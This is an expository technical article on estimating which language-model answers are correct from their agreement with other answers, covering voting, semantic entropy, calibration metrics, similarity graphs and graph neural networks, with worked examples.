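# Graph neural networks over similarity graphs of model answers: estimating which answers are reliable

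## Judging an answer by its agreement with other answers

Reliability estimation means assigning an answer a probability of being correct. For answers from a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it), one approach is to collect several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree. Since 2024, several research groups have joined such answers into a similarity graph, whose nodes are answers and whose edges record how similar two answers are. They then train a graph neural network to estimate which answers are right. The network updates each node's numbers by combining them with those of its neighbours. Whether it is worth using depends on how well simpler methods work, the simplest of which is to count how many times each answer was given.

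Language models write wrong answers as smoothly as right ones. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong but differs by only one letter. Mistakes like this affect the meaning of a sentence but not its style, so even people find them hard to spot, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Graph-based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models*.

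Newer models still often guess when they do not know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often this happens with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. In November 2026 it reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). These rates cover only questions the model does not know the answer to, so they are not overall error rates, and a model with a high rate can still know a lot. Astra, for example, ranked second in factual accuracy on the same test, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

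### Why agreement is evidence

A language model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Asking the same question ten times can therefore produce ten different answers. A setting called the temperature controls how much the choices vary. Near zero, the most likely token is nearly always picked, and higher values make the other tokens more likely to be picked. Researchers can also ask a panel of several models the question once each and combine their answers.

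Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) illustrate repeated sampling with a school problem in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Henry rides 60 miles, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem asks for the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM model took the likeliest token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two randomly sampled answers both reached the correct answer, 25, one by subtracting 20 and 15 from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. The hypothesis is that correct lines of reasoning agree on their final answer more often than incorrect ones do, because different mistakes tend to produce different numbers.

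Suppose two models each answer correctly 60% of the time, independently of each other, and a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of ten. They are both right with probability 0.36, and they give the same wrong answer with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.016. When they agree, they are therefore right with probability 0.36/0.376, or about 96%. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so the probability falls to 0.36/0.52, or about 69%. If the two models always made the same mistakes, agreement would add nothing and the probability would stay at 60%.

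Wang and colleagues' self-consistency method samples many answers, extracts the final result from each, and returns the most common one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, PaLM got 56.5% right with a single answer and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the text, adjusted for length, reached 74.1%, no better than plain counting, because the model assigned nearly the same probability to all of its solutions. But the winning answer was right more often when a larger share of the samples agreed on it.

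*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a vote can find the correct answer even if the model produces it only 30% of the time, so long as the wrong answers are scattered. The result depends on the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the most common wrong one. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that when this gap is negative, the chance of recovering the correct answer shrinks exponentially with more samples, and the vote settles on the wrong answer. Votes alone cannot reveal whether the gap is positive or negative for a given question, so finding out requires labels, meaning answers already marked as correct or incorrect.

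### Vote share and semantic entropy

An answer's vote share is the fraction of answers that give the same final answer. If a model answers a question ten times and gives Lima six times, Quito three times and Bogotá once, the vote shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Counting is easy when answers are numbers or option letters. With free text it takes more work, since "10 cents" and "$0.10" are one answer in two spellings, an example from Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, deal with this in three steps. They sample a set of answers. They then group the answers by meaning, putting two together if each one implies the other in the context of the question; a smaller language model makes that judgement, and it matched human labels about 93% of the time on one dataset and 95% on another. Finally they add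 up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy of the result, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over the meanings:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the probability of meaning $c$, and SE is the semantic entropy. In the paper's example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33.

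Many commercial models do not reveal their probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues use a discrete version that puts each group's share of the samples in place of $p(c)$. For the ten answers about Lima, Quito and Bogotá this gives

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.$$

Semantic entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and $\ln 10$, about 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. Unlike a vote share, which describes one answer, it depends on how all the answers to a question are split. If the votes had split 6 and 4, the leading answer would still have a share of 0.6, but the entropy would be 0.67. If the other four answers had each meant something different, the entropy would be 1.23. A recent variant, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), groups answers by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that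 similar meanings get similar lists.

Kuhn and colleagues tested whether errors scatter by drawing ten answers per question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for questions the model got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supporting passage, the averages were closer, at 1.77 and 1.27.

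### Why a vote share is not a probability

A vote share of 0.6 can be read as a 60% chance of being right only if vote shares are calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated method gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.8, 80 of them should be correct. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) describes what calibration would require of votes. On 20 four-option questions whose votes all split 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the leading option would have to be correct on exactly 12 questions, the runner-up on 4, and the other two on 2 each.

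A model's samples are not guaranteed to behave this way. The vote share measures how concentrated the model's output is, and lowering the temperature concentrates it further without adding any knowledge. The vote share also depends on the number of options. With four options, the leading one always gets at least a quarter of the votes, even if the model picks at random.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how often agreed answers were wrong, using 265,000 samples that participants in a graduate computer science course had drawn from OpenAI's 2025 gpt-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's 50 samples agreed in 77% of cases. In 48% of those cases, the agreed answer was wrong. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the smaller gpt-4.1-mini did better but was still wrong in 28% of its high-agreement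 cases. Higher agreement did go with more correct answers in all twelve combinations that Ding examined, though the rank correlation never reached 0.6.

### Three measures of a reliability score

A method can rank answers in the wrong order, or rank them correctly but give them inaccurate scores. Researchers use three measures to detect these errors, and an invented example with ten answers can illustrate all three. Suppose a method gives five answers a score of 0.9, and four of them are correct. It gives the other five a score of 0.7, and only one of them is correct.

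Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy over bins of confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write it as

$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the number of answers overall, and $acc$ and $conf$ are the accuracy and the mean confidence in the bin. The upper five answers have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.1. The lower five have 0.7 and 0.2, a gap of 0.5. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.30.

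The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. At a predicted probability of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a correct answer and 0.81 for an incorrect one. At 0.7, the squared differences are 0.09 and 0.49. The ten squared differences add up to 2.90, so the Brier score is 0.29.

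AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and 1 is perfect. Five correct and five incorrect answers make 25 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer scores higher in 16 pairs, ties in 8 and scores lower in 1, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25, or 0.80.

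This score ranks answers well but is badly calibrated. Replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.7 with 0.2 would fix the calibration without changing the ranking. The table adds a third method, which gives every answer 0.5.

| Scores given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

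The third method has a perfect ECE but is useless for telling answers apart, so a low ECE means little without the AUROC or the Brier score. The Brier score worsens with both kinds of failure. In Ding's results, gpt-4.1's vote shares on GPQA, read as probabilities, had an ECE of 0.41 and a Brier score of 0.42. Assigning 50% to every answer, regardless of the votes, would have given a better Brier score of 0.25.

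Semantic entropy is evaluated mainly by how well it ranks answers, because it is not a probability. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.79 for counting the distinct meanings. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task. They also tested a classifier trained on labelled questions to predict, from the model's internal state, whether its answer would be correct. This classifier did not use agreement between samples, and it reached 0.687. It had only 400 training questions per dataset, so more labels might have narrowed the gap, but semantic entropy needed no labels.

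### Correcting the scale with labelled answers

Post-hoc calibration learns a function that converts the existing score into a probability. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) names Platt scaling and isotonic regression as the two most popular methods. Both need a set of labelled answers held back for this purpose.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

$$q = \sigma(az + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

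Here $z$ is the raw score, for instance the vote share, and $q$ is the corrected probability. The fitting procedure picks the $a$ and $b$ that make the observed labels most likely. For the ten invented answers these are roughly 13.9 and −11.1, which turn 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.7 into 0.2, the second row of the table. As long as $a$ is positive the curve only ever rises, so Platt scaling leaves the ranking as it was and the AUROC stays at 0.80. (The ECE of zero flatters the method, since the same ten answers both set the scale and tested it.)

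Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function that comes closest to the labels in squared error, without assuming an S-shape. Suppose that answers with vote shares of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 turn out to be correct 30%, 50%, 40% and 70% of the time, with equally many answers at each level. Because accuracy falls between 0.6 and 0.7, the method pools those two groups and gives both 45%. Pooling can create ties, but it never reverses the order of two answers. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), which uses a panel's vote share with each of these corrections as a baseline, notes that isotonic regression can fix distortions that an S-curve cannot follow, but has more variance.

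*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) applied both methods to scores computed from the token probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on mathematics questions, and reported ECE reductions of 39% to 93%. The methods work on any single number, so they can also be applied to vote shares. They assume that the labelled answers resemble future ones, so a scale fitted on trivia may not hold for medicine.

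Using only a single number also limits these methods. They give an answer with six votes out of ten the same corrected probability whether the other four answers agreed with one another or all differed, and whether they nearly matched it or contradicted it. Li and colleagues argue that hand-made summaries of agreement miss part of the pattern, so they train a network on the similarities between all the answers instead.

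## Turning a set of answers into a graph

To build a similarity graph, a researcher has to decide which numbers to attach to each answer's node and which nodes to connect. Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" five times. Answers A, B and C give Canberra, which is correct, and answers D and E give Sydney. The graph has five nodes and up to ten edges, and the vote shares are 0.6 for Canberra and 0.4 for Sydney.

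Some researchers instead apply graph neural networks to graphs that each cover a single answer. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) describes CHARM, a system that uses the tokens of a prompt and one answer as nodes. Its edges are based on attention scores, the weights a language model gives to earlier tokens. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses the reasoning steps within one answer as nodes. Graphs like these contain no information about whether a second answer would agree with the first.

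### What a node carries

A node could simply carry the answer's embedding. To compare two embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$, most systems use cosine similarity,

$$\cos(e_i, e_j) = \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert},$$

which depends on the direction of the two lists and not on their length. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, and (3, 4) and (4, 3) have 0.96. For the Australian example, suppose that any two answers naming the same city have a similarity of 0.9 and any two naming different cities have 0.4. (These values are invented.)

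Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, condenses such similarities into agreement features, numbers that summarise how an answer relates to the others. Several of them can be worked out for the example:

| Agreement feature | Canberra (A, B, C) | Sydney (D, E) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity to the other answers | 0.65 | 0.525 |
| Highest similarity to another answer | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lowest similarity to another answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
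| Size of the answer's cluster | 3 | 2 |
| Member of the largest cluster | yes | no |

Kallem's nodes also carry features unrelated to agreement, including the confidence the model states when asked, the average log-probability of the tokens in its final answer, and which model wrote the answer. Li and colleagues attach only a cluster number to each answer. They cluster the embeddings and number the clusters from largest to smallest, starting at 0, so A, B and C would get a 0 and D and E would get a 1.

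Both systems use the raw embeddings only to compute similarities and clusters, not as node features. Li and colleagues do this deliberately, because a network that never receives the text cannot learn to depend on the subject matter of its training questions. This should help it on questions from other fields.

Agreement features make it harder to tell what a graph network adds. A per-answer classifier, which scores one answer at a time, can take the columns of this table as input and so use information about agreement without a graph. But the averages don't show which answers they were computed from. A mean similarity of 0.65 looks the same whether the close neighbours came from a strong model or a weak one. A graph network can in principle use that difference because it works with each neighbour's own features.

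### Where the edges go

The simplest rule, which Li and colleagues use, joins every pair of answers with an edge weighted by their cosine similarity. In the example, this gives all ten possible edges, four with a weight of 0.9 and six with 0.4. The graph keeps every similarity score, but the network has to learn from the weights alone that some neighbours matter less.

A threshold removes the weak edges. With Kallem's example value of 0.7, the graph keeps the three edges among the Canberra answers and the one between the Sydney answers, and splits into two pieces. An answer that resembles no other has no neighbours. The threshold has to suit the embedding model, since a similarity of 0.7 can mean that two answers are nearly identical under one model but only loosely related in topic under another.

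The third rule joins each node to its k most similar neighbours, even if the similarity is low. With k = 2, each Canberra answer links to the other two. Each Sydney answer has only one partner, so its second edge must go to a Canberra answer, and the graph no longer separates the groups. *MemReward* (2026), which links questions instead of answers, gives a real example of such forced edges. One question's seven nearest neighbours had similarities ranging from 0.817 to 0.456, and only two would have passed a threshold of 0.7.

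Kallem tried both thresholds and nearest neighbours and reports that the choice made little difference to performance, as long as the edges reflected real similarity in meaning. This is weak evidence that the choice would not matter in larger graphs, because Kallem's panels had three models, so each graph had at most three edges.

### What cosine similarity misses

An embedding summarises a whole text, but the part that makes an answer right or wrong can be very small. Two long solutions to a mathematics problem can have almost identical embeddings if they differ only in the last line, where one gives 25 and the other 40. The opposite error occurs with short answers. "Paris" and "the capital of France" name the same city but share no words, and an embedding model may place them far apart.

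*MemReward* addresses a related worry, that the length of a reasoning text or a shared template dominates its embedding. Across its data, longer reasoning was slightly less similar to its nearest neighbours (a correlation of −0.287), so length was not making texts look alike. This does not rule out an effect from the template. The system avoids most of the problem by using only question embeddings to decide which questions to connect.

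Another remedy is to compare the conclusions separately from the reasoning. *GRAPHEVAL* (2026) breaks each answer's reasoning into atomic facts, joins them by their dependencies, and scores two answers by

$$S = \beta\, S_{conc} + (1-\beta)\, e^{-\gamma d^2}.$$

Here $S_{conc}$ is the cosine similarity of the final facts, $d$ is a normalised edit distance between the two reasoning graphs (roughly, how many changes would turn one into the other), and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are settings. A high $\beta$ gives most of the weight to the answers' conclusions. When answers end in a number or an option letter, a program can extract and compare them directly, without embeddings.

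Word overlap takes even less computation but can miss more serious differences in meaning. Jaccard similarity divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words across both. "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is not Canberra" contradict each other but score 0.8, because they share four of five distinct words.

### Edges from entailment

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. An NLI classifier gives a probability to each outcome. Semantic entropy uses such a classifier to sort answers into groups, which requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair belongs together. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) keeps the probabilities and uses them as edge weights. Because the probability that answer $i$ implies answer $j$ can differ from the reverse, it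 averages the two directions.

They tested two versions of these edges, one using the probability of entailment and the other using one minus the probability of contradiction. Entailment worked better, and one of their examples suggests why. A model asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating gave ten answers, including "a large flock of birds", "because they were" and "because it happened just as farming season began". Hardly any of these contradict one another, so contradiction edges made the model look certain. But the answers don't entail one another either, so entailment edges correctly indicated high uncertainty.

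Measuring entailment takes more computation than cosine similarity. For thirty answers, an embedding model runs thirty times, while checking every pair for entailment in both directions takes 870 runs of the classifier. The classifier also makes mistakes. *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (Da, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "How many students became heroes?" One answer is "Three students became heroes" and another lists three names, Andrew Willis, Chris Willis and Reece Galea. Both fit the source passage, yet their similarity is near zero by entailment and by word overlap. Da and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite terse answers as full statements before comparing them, so that "These three" becomes "Three students became heroes".

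### Scores that need no training

Once the edges have weights, a short calculation can turn the graph into a reliability score. Lin and colleagues proposed three such scores, which Li and colleagues collectively call GraphSpectral. They are easiest to follow on the Australian example if the weight is 1 between answers that agree and between each answer and itself, and 0 between answers that do not agree.

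The degree of a node is the sum of its edge weights, here divided by the number of answers. If edges have weight 1 between matching answers and 0 between the rest, degree equals vote share, which is 3/5 for each Canberra answer and 2/5 for each Sydney answer. With the cosine weights of 0.9 and 0.4, the degrees become 0.72 and 0.62, so the Canberra answers still rank higher, but the gap is half as large.

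The other two scores use the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the edge weights $W$ and the diagonal matrix $D$ of undivided degrees:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}, \qquad U = \sum_{k} \max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k).$$

The $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $L$, which describe how connected the graph is. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces in the graph. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so $U$ is 2, the number of different answers. With graded edges, $U$ becomes a fractional count of different answers, and the cosine weights give 1.48.

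With cosine edges, $U$ can be computed from the degrees alone, so it adds no information to them. A matrix of cosine similarities has no negative eigenvalues, so the maximum in the formula never changes a term, and $U$ equals the sum of one over each undivided degree. This sum is 3 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 2 for the clean edges and 3/3.6 + 2/3.1 = 1.48 for the cosine weights.

Eccentricity, the remaining score, is an answer's distance from the average position of all the answers, and a shorter distance means more confidence. Each answer's coordinates come from the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. With two eigenvectors, the Canberra answers are all at (0.58, 0) and the Sydney answers at (0, 0.71). The average position is (0.35, 0.28), which is 0.37 from the Canberra answers and 0.55 from the Sydney answers.

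Like semantic entropy, the eigenvalue sum gives one score for the whole question, so it cannot be used to rank Canberra above Sydney. It would also be 2 if the answers were split four to one. Degree and eccentricity can score each answer separately, so they are the closer comparison for a graph network that also scores individual answers.

Lin and colleagues tested the scores by drawing 20 answers per question, discarding the most uncertain questions first, and measuring accuracy on the remaining questions. The area under the resulting curve is the average accuracy over all discard rates. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on TriviaQA, with edges based on entailment.

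| Score used to discard questions | Area under the accuracy curve (%) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 61.2 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 78.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 79.2 |
| Eccentricity | 84.7 |
| Eigenvalue sum | 85.0 |
| Degree | 85.3 |
| Perfect order | 87.0 |

Keeping only the half of the questions with the best degree scores raised accuracy from 62% to around 90%. On the same questions with LLaMA 2, however, semantic entropy reached 94.0%, slightly above the three graph scores, which all reached about 93.1%. Lin and colleagues found across their experiments that the choice among entailment, contradiction and word overlap mattered more than the choice among degree, eccentricity and eigenvalue sum.

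These scores are still used as baselines, for instance in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026). *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) evaluates them alongside a newer score, kernel language entropy. It models heat spreading along the graph's edges for a set time and computes an entropy from the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. After a long time on the clean example, only two equal eigenvalues are left, one per city, so the entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

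A trained network has to beat these untrained scores to justify the work of labeling its training data. The comparison is fair only if the untrained scores are also calibrated on those labels, using Platt scaling or isotonic regression. Li and colleagues include GraphSpectral calibrated each way among their baselines.

### Directed edges and logical graphs

Averaging the two directions of entailment hides any difference between them. For example, "in 1926" implies "in the 1920s", but not the reverse. Da and colleagues keep a separate edge for each direction, weighted by the probability of entailment plus the Jaccard similarity. They then compute the eigenvalue sum from a version of the Laplacian that allows for one-way edges. Finally, they put this sum and an existing uncertainty score on a common scale and average the two.

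On CoQA questions answered by GPT-3.5, this raised the AUROC of counting distinct meanings from 0.510 to 0.666. It raised the AUROC of degree on an undirected entailment graph only from 0.676 to 0.680. All eleven combinations in that comparison scored between 0.647 and 0.681, so the size of the gain depended mostly on how weak the partner score was. The combined method also rewrote terse answers, so even the 0.004 gain over degree is not due to direction alone.

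Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, make fuller use of the logic in a score called Logical Graph Uncertainty (LGU). It groups answers that imply each other, as semantic entropy does, and draws an arrow from each specific group to any more general group it implies. Groups with no arrow pointing at them are the most specific claims, called roots. Each root collects its own probability and that of every group it implies, and the method rescales these totals to add up to 1 and computes their entropy, $H$. It then checks which roots contradict one another:

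$$LGU = (1 + c)\,H,$$

where $c$ is the fraction of pairs of roots that are incompatible.

Suppose five of ten answers are "in 1926" and five are "in the 1920s". Semantic entropy treats these as two meanings and gives 0.69. LGU finds a single root, 1926, and gives 0. In the Australian example, neither answer implies the other, so both are roots. Their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, which gives an entropy of 0.67. The two answers contradict each other, so $c$ is 1 and LGU doubles the score to 1.35.

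The rule for passing probability to specific claims can make the model appear fully certain even when it rarely gives the specific answer. If nine answers were "in the 1920s" and only one was "in 1926", there would still be one root and LGU would still be 0, even though the model named the year once in ten attempts and could easily be wrong about it.

Dong and colleagues tested LGU on four question-answering datasets with eight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. LGU's mean rank among six methods across AUROC, calibration error and the accuracy curve was 1.76, ahead of kernel language entropy at 2.08 and semantic entropy at 2.89. Much of its lead over kernel language entropy came from calibration, since their mean ranks on AUROC alone were 1.54 and 1.63. A supervised classifier that used the language model's internal state but not the agreement between answers had a mean rank of 4.94.

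The largest AUROC gain over semantic entropy came from Falcon-7b-instruct on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Semantic entropy scored 0.681. Passing probability along the arrows raised this to 0.735, and adding the penalty for contradictions raised it to 0.752. Kernel language entropy, which uses neither method, reached 0.732. The 95% intervals are about ±0.05, so they overlap. Gains tended to be larger where more questions had answers that implied one another (correlation 0.57), as the design would predict.

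All of this depends on the entailment classifier. Dong and colleagues checked 4,863 chains in which the classifier had labeled A as implying B and B as implying C, and in 97.0% of them it also labeled A as implying C. Of 5,339 contradictions, 92.8% held in both directions. These checks measure the classifier's consistency, not its accuracy. The tests also covered only short answers, because each claim in a long answer would need matching against the claims in every other answer. LGU did slightly worse than semantic entropy in some of the results, although the paper describes it as never underperforming. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-32B, for example, LGU had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.866 for semantic entropy.

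## How graph attention passes information between answers

A graph neural network learns its formula from labelled answers, whereas degree, eccentricity and LGU are fixed formulas that need no labels. The network repeats its basic operation, message passing, a few times before a final step turns the result into a probability.

### Message passing step by step

Let $h_i$ be the list of numbers attached to answer $i$, which initially contains the answer's features, such as the model's stated confidence. For each answer, one layer of the network multiplies each neighbour's list by a matrix of learned weights to get a message. It then combines the messages into one list, for example by averaging them, and applies a nonlinear function to that list, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer repeats the process with the new lists.

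After one layer, an answer's list depends on its direct neighbours, and after two it also depends on their neighbours. If every pair of answers has an edge, each answer receives a message from all the others in one layer. If a threshold has split the five Australian answers into a Canberra group and a Sydney group, no number of layers will pass information between them.

The learned weights are the same for every answer and every question. A network trained on graphs of ten answers can therefore run on a graph of five, and the order of the answers makes no difference.

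*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) fits more than 200 graph networks into one general form, which separates the content of the messages from where they go and how much weight they get. In this form, a GCN and a GAT send the same messages, but the GCN takes the weights from the edges, while the GAT computes them from the nodes' features.

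### Weights from the edges: the GCN

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the GCN and tested it mainly on sorting scientific papers by subject, with citations as edges. For one node, its layer is

$$h_i' = \varphi\Bigl(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{w_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\,\Theta h_j\Bigr).$$

Here $N(i)$ contains answer $i$ and its neighbours, so an answer keeps some of its own information. The edge between $i$ and $j$ has weight $w_{ij}$, and the edge from an answer to itself has weight 1. The undivided degree of node $i$ is $d_i$, $\Theta$ is the matrix of learned weights, and $\varphi$ is the nonlinear function. Training changes only $\Theta$. The fractions depend only on the graph and form the matrix $I - L$, where $L$ is the same Laplacian that gives the eigenvalue sum.

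In the Australian graph with a threshold and a weight of 1 on every remaining edge, each Canberra answer has a degree of 3, so the layer gives a weight of 1/3 to each of its three messages, including its own. Each Sydney answer has a degree of 2, so its two messages get a weight of 1/2 each. In both groups, the layer takes an average. Where degrees differ, the square root reduces the weight of neighbours that have many edges.

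### Weights from the features: the GAT

A GCN gives two neighbours the same weight if their edges and degrees match, even if a strong model wrote one answer and a weak model wrote the other. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, let the network learn the weights instead. It first computes a raw score for each pair of neighbours,

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\bigl(a^{\top}(\Theta h_i \,\|\, \Theta h_j)\bigr),$$

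where $\|$ joins two lists end to end and $a$ is a list of learned weights that turns the joined list into one number. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. A softmax then converts the raw scores of all of an answer's neighbours into weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses them to add up the messages:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad h_i' = \varphi\Bigl(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij}\,\Theta h_j\Bigr).$$

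Suppose an answer has three neighbours with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If each neighbour's message is a single quality value, and the values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.81. A plain mean would be 0.63, because it gives the lowest-quality neighbour a third of the weight.

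In this design, the edges only determine which pairs of answers get a raw score, so an edge with a similarity of 0.9 has the same effect as one with 0.4. If the graph joins every pair of answers, a standard GAT therefore does not use the cosine similarities unless the designer adds them to the raw score or includes them in the node features.

A GAT usually runs several of these calculations side by side, each with its own $\Theta$ and $a$. Each one is called a head, and Veličković and colleagues found that using several makes training more stable. The middle layers join the outputs of the heads end to end. The last layer averages them, and for a yes-or-no question such as whether an answer is correct, it applies the same sigmoid $\sigma$ as Platt scaling:

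$$p_i = \sigma\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij}^{k}\,\Theta^{k} h_j\Bigr).$$

$K$ is the number of heads, and in this layer each $\Theta^{k}$ turns a list into a single number. The result $p_i$ is the estimated probability that answer $i$ is correct.

Training adjusts every $\Theta$ and $a$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss over the labelled answers,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \bigl(y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr),$$

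where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. An estimate of 0.81 adds 0.21 to the loss if the answer is correct and 1.66 if it is not. Like the Brier score, this loss is lowest on average when the estimates match the true frequencies. It therefore rewards calibration on the training questions, but it does not guarantee calibration on new ones.

### Attention does not count supporters

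Suppose each of the three neighbours in the example now has an exact copy. The exponentials add up to 22.21, every weight halves, and the six weighted values again add up to 0.81, so doubling the support doesn't change the result. Zhang and Xie (2019), in *Improving Attention Mechanism in Graph Neural Networks via Cardinality Preservation*, proved that this happens with every softmax attention function, however well trained. They also proved that the only cases every such function must confuse are pairs of nodes with the same features whose neighbourhoods contain the same features in the same proportions but differ in size.

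A GAT averages the messages from an answer's neighbours, which is a serious limitation for similarity graphs because the number of supporters is the main evidence. If all five answers in the Australian graph with a threshold have identical features, each Canberra answer averages three identical messages and each Sydney answer averages two, so a GAT produces the same output for all five. So does a GCN, since its weights add up to 1 in both groups. A layer that added up the messages without normalising them would give each Canberra answer three times the message and each Sydney answer twice the message.

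In *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) showed that combining messages with a sum can preserve the whole collection of neighbours, including how often each kind occurs. A mean preserves only the proportions, and a maximum preserves only which kinds are present. The result for sums assumes that the features come from a countable set, such as whole numbers or categories. If features can be any real numbers, a node may need as many different ways of combining messages as it has neighbours, according to *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021).

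Xu and colleagues tested networks that combine neighbors' features with a mean or a sum, and Zhang and Xie tested networks that use attention. Both groups classified whole graphs from two Reddit datasets, one with two classes and the other with five. Every node had the same features, so the networks could only use the graphs' structure to tell the classes apart.

| How the network combines messages | Accuracy, two classes (%) | Accuracy, five classes (%) |
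|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Mean, with degree as a node feature | 71.2 | 41.3 |
| Sum | 92.4 | 57.5 |
| Attention | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Attention, with degree as a node feature | 76.7 | 43.7 |
| Attention, multiplied by the number of neighbours | 92.6 | 57.2 |

The mean and unmodified attention were exactly at chance. Adding the degree as a feature recovered only part of the loss, although in principle the sum can be reconstructed from the mean and the degree. These graphs had over 400 nodes on average, so the gap may be much smaller with five or ten answers. Zhang and Xie also tested the models on deciding whether a node belongs to a triangle, a task that scores single nodes, as reliability estimation does. Unmodified attention reached 78.4%, and their modified versions all reached about 91%.

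Their first modification adds the plain sum of the messages to the attention output, and their second multiplies the output by the number of neighbours. In the example with quality values, the first gives 2.71 for three neighbours and 4.61 for six, and the second gives 2.44 and 4.88.

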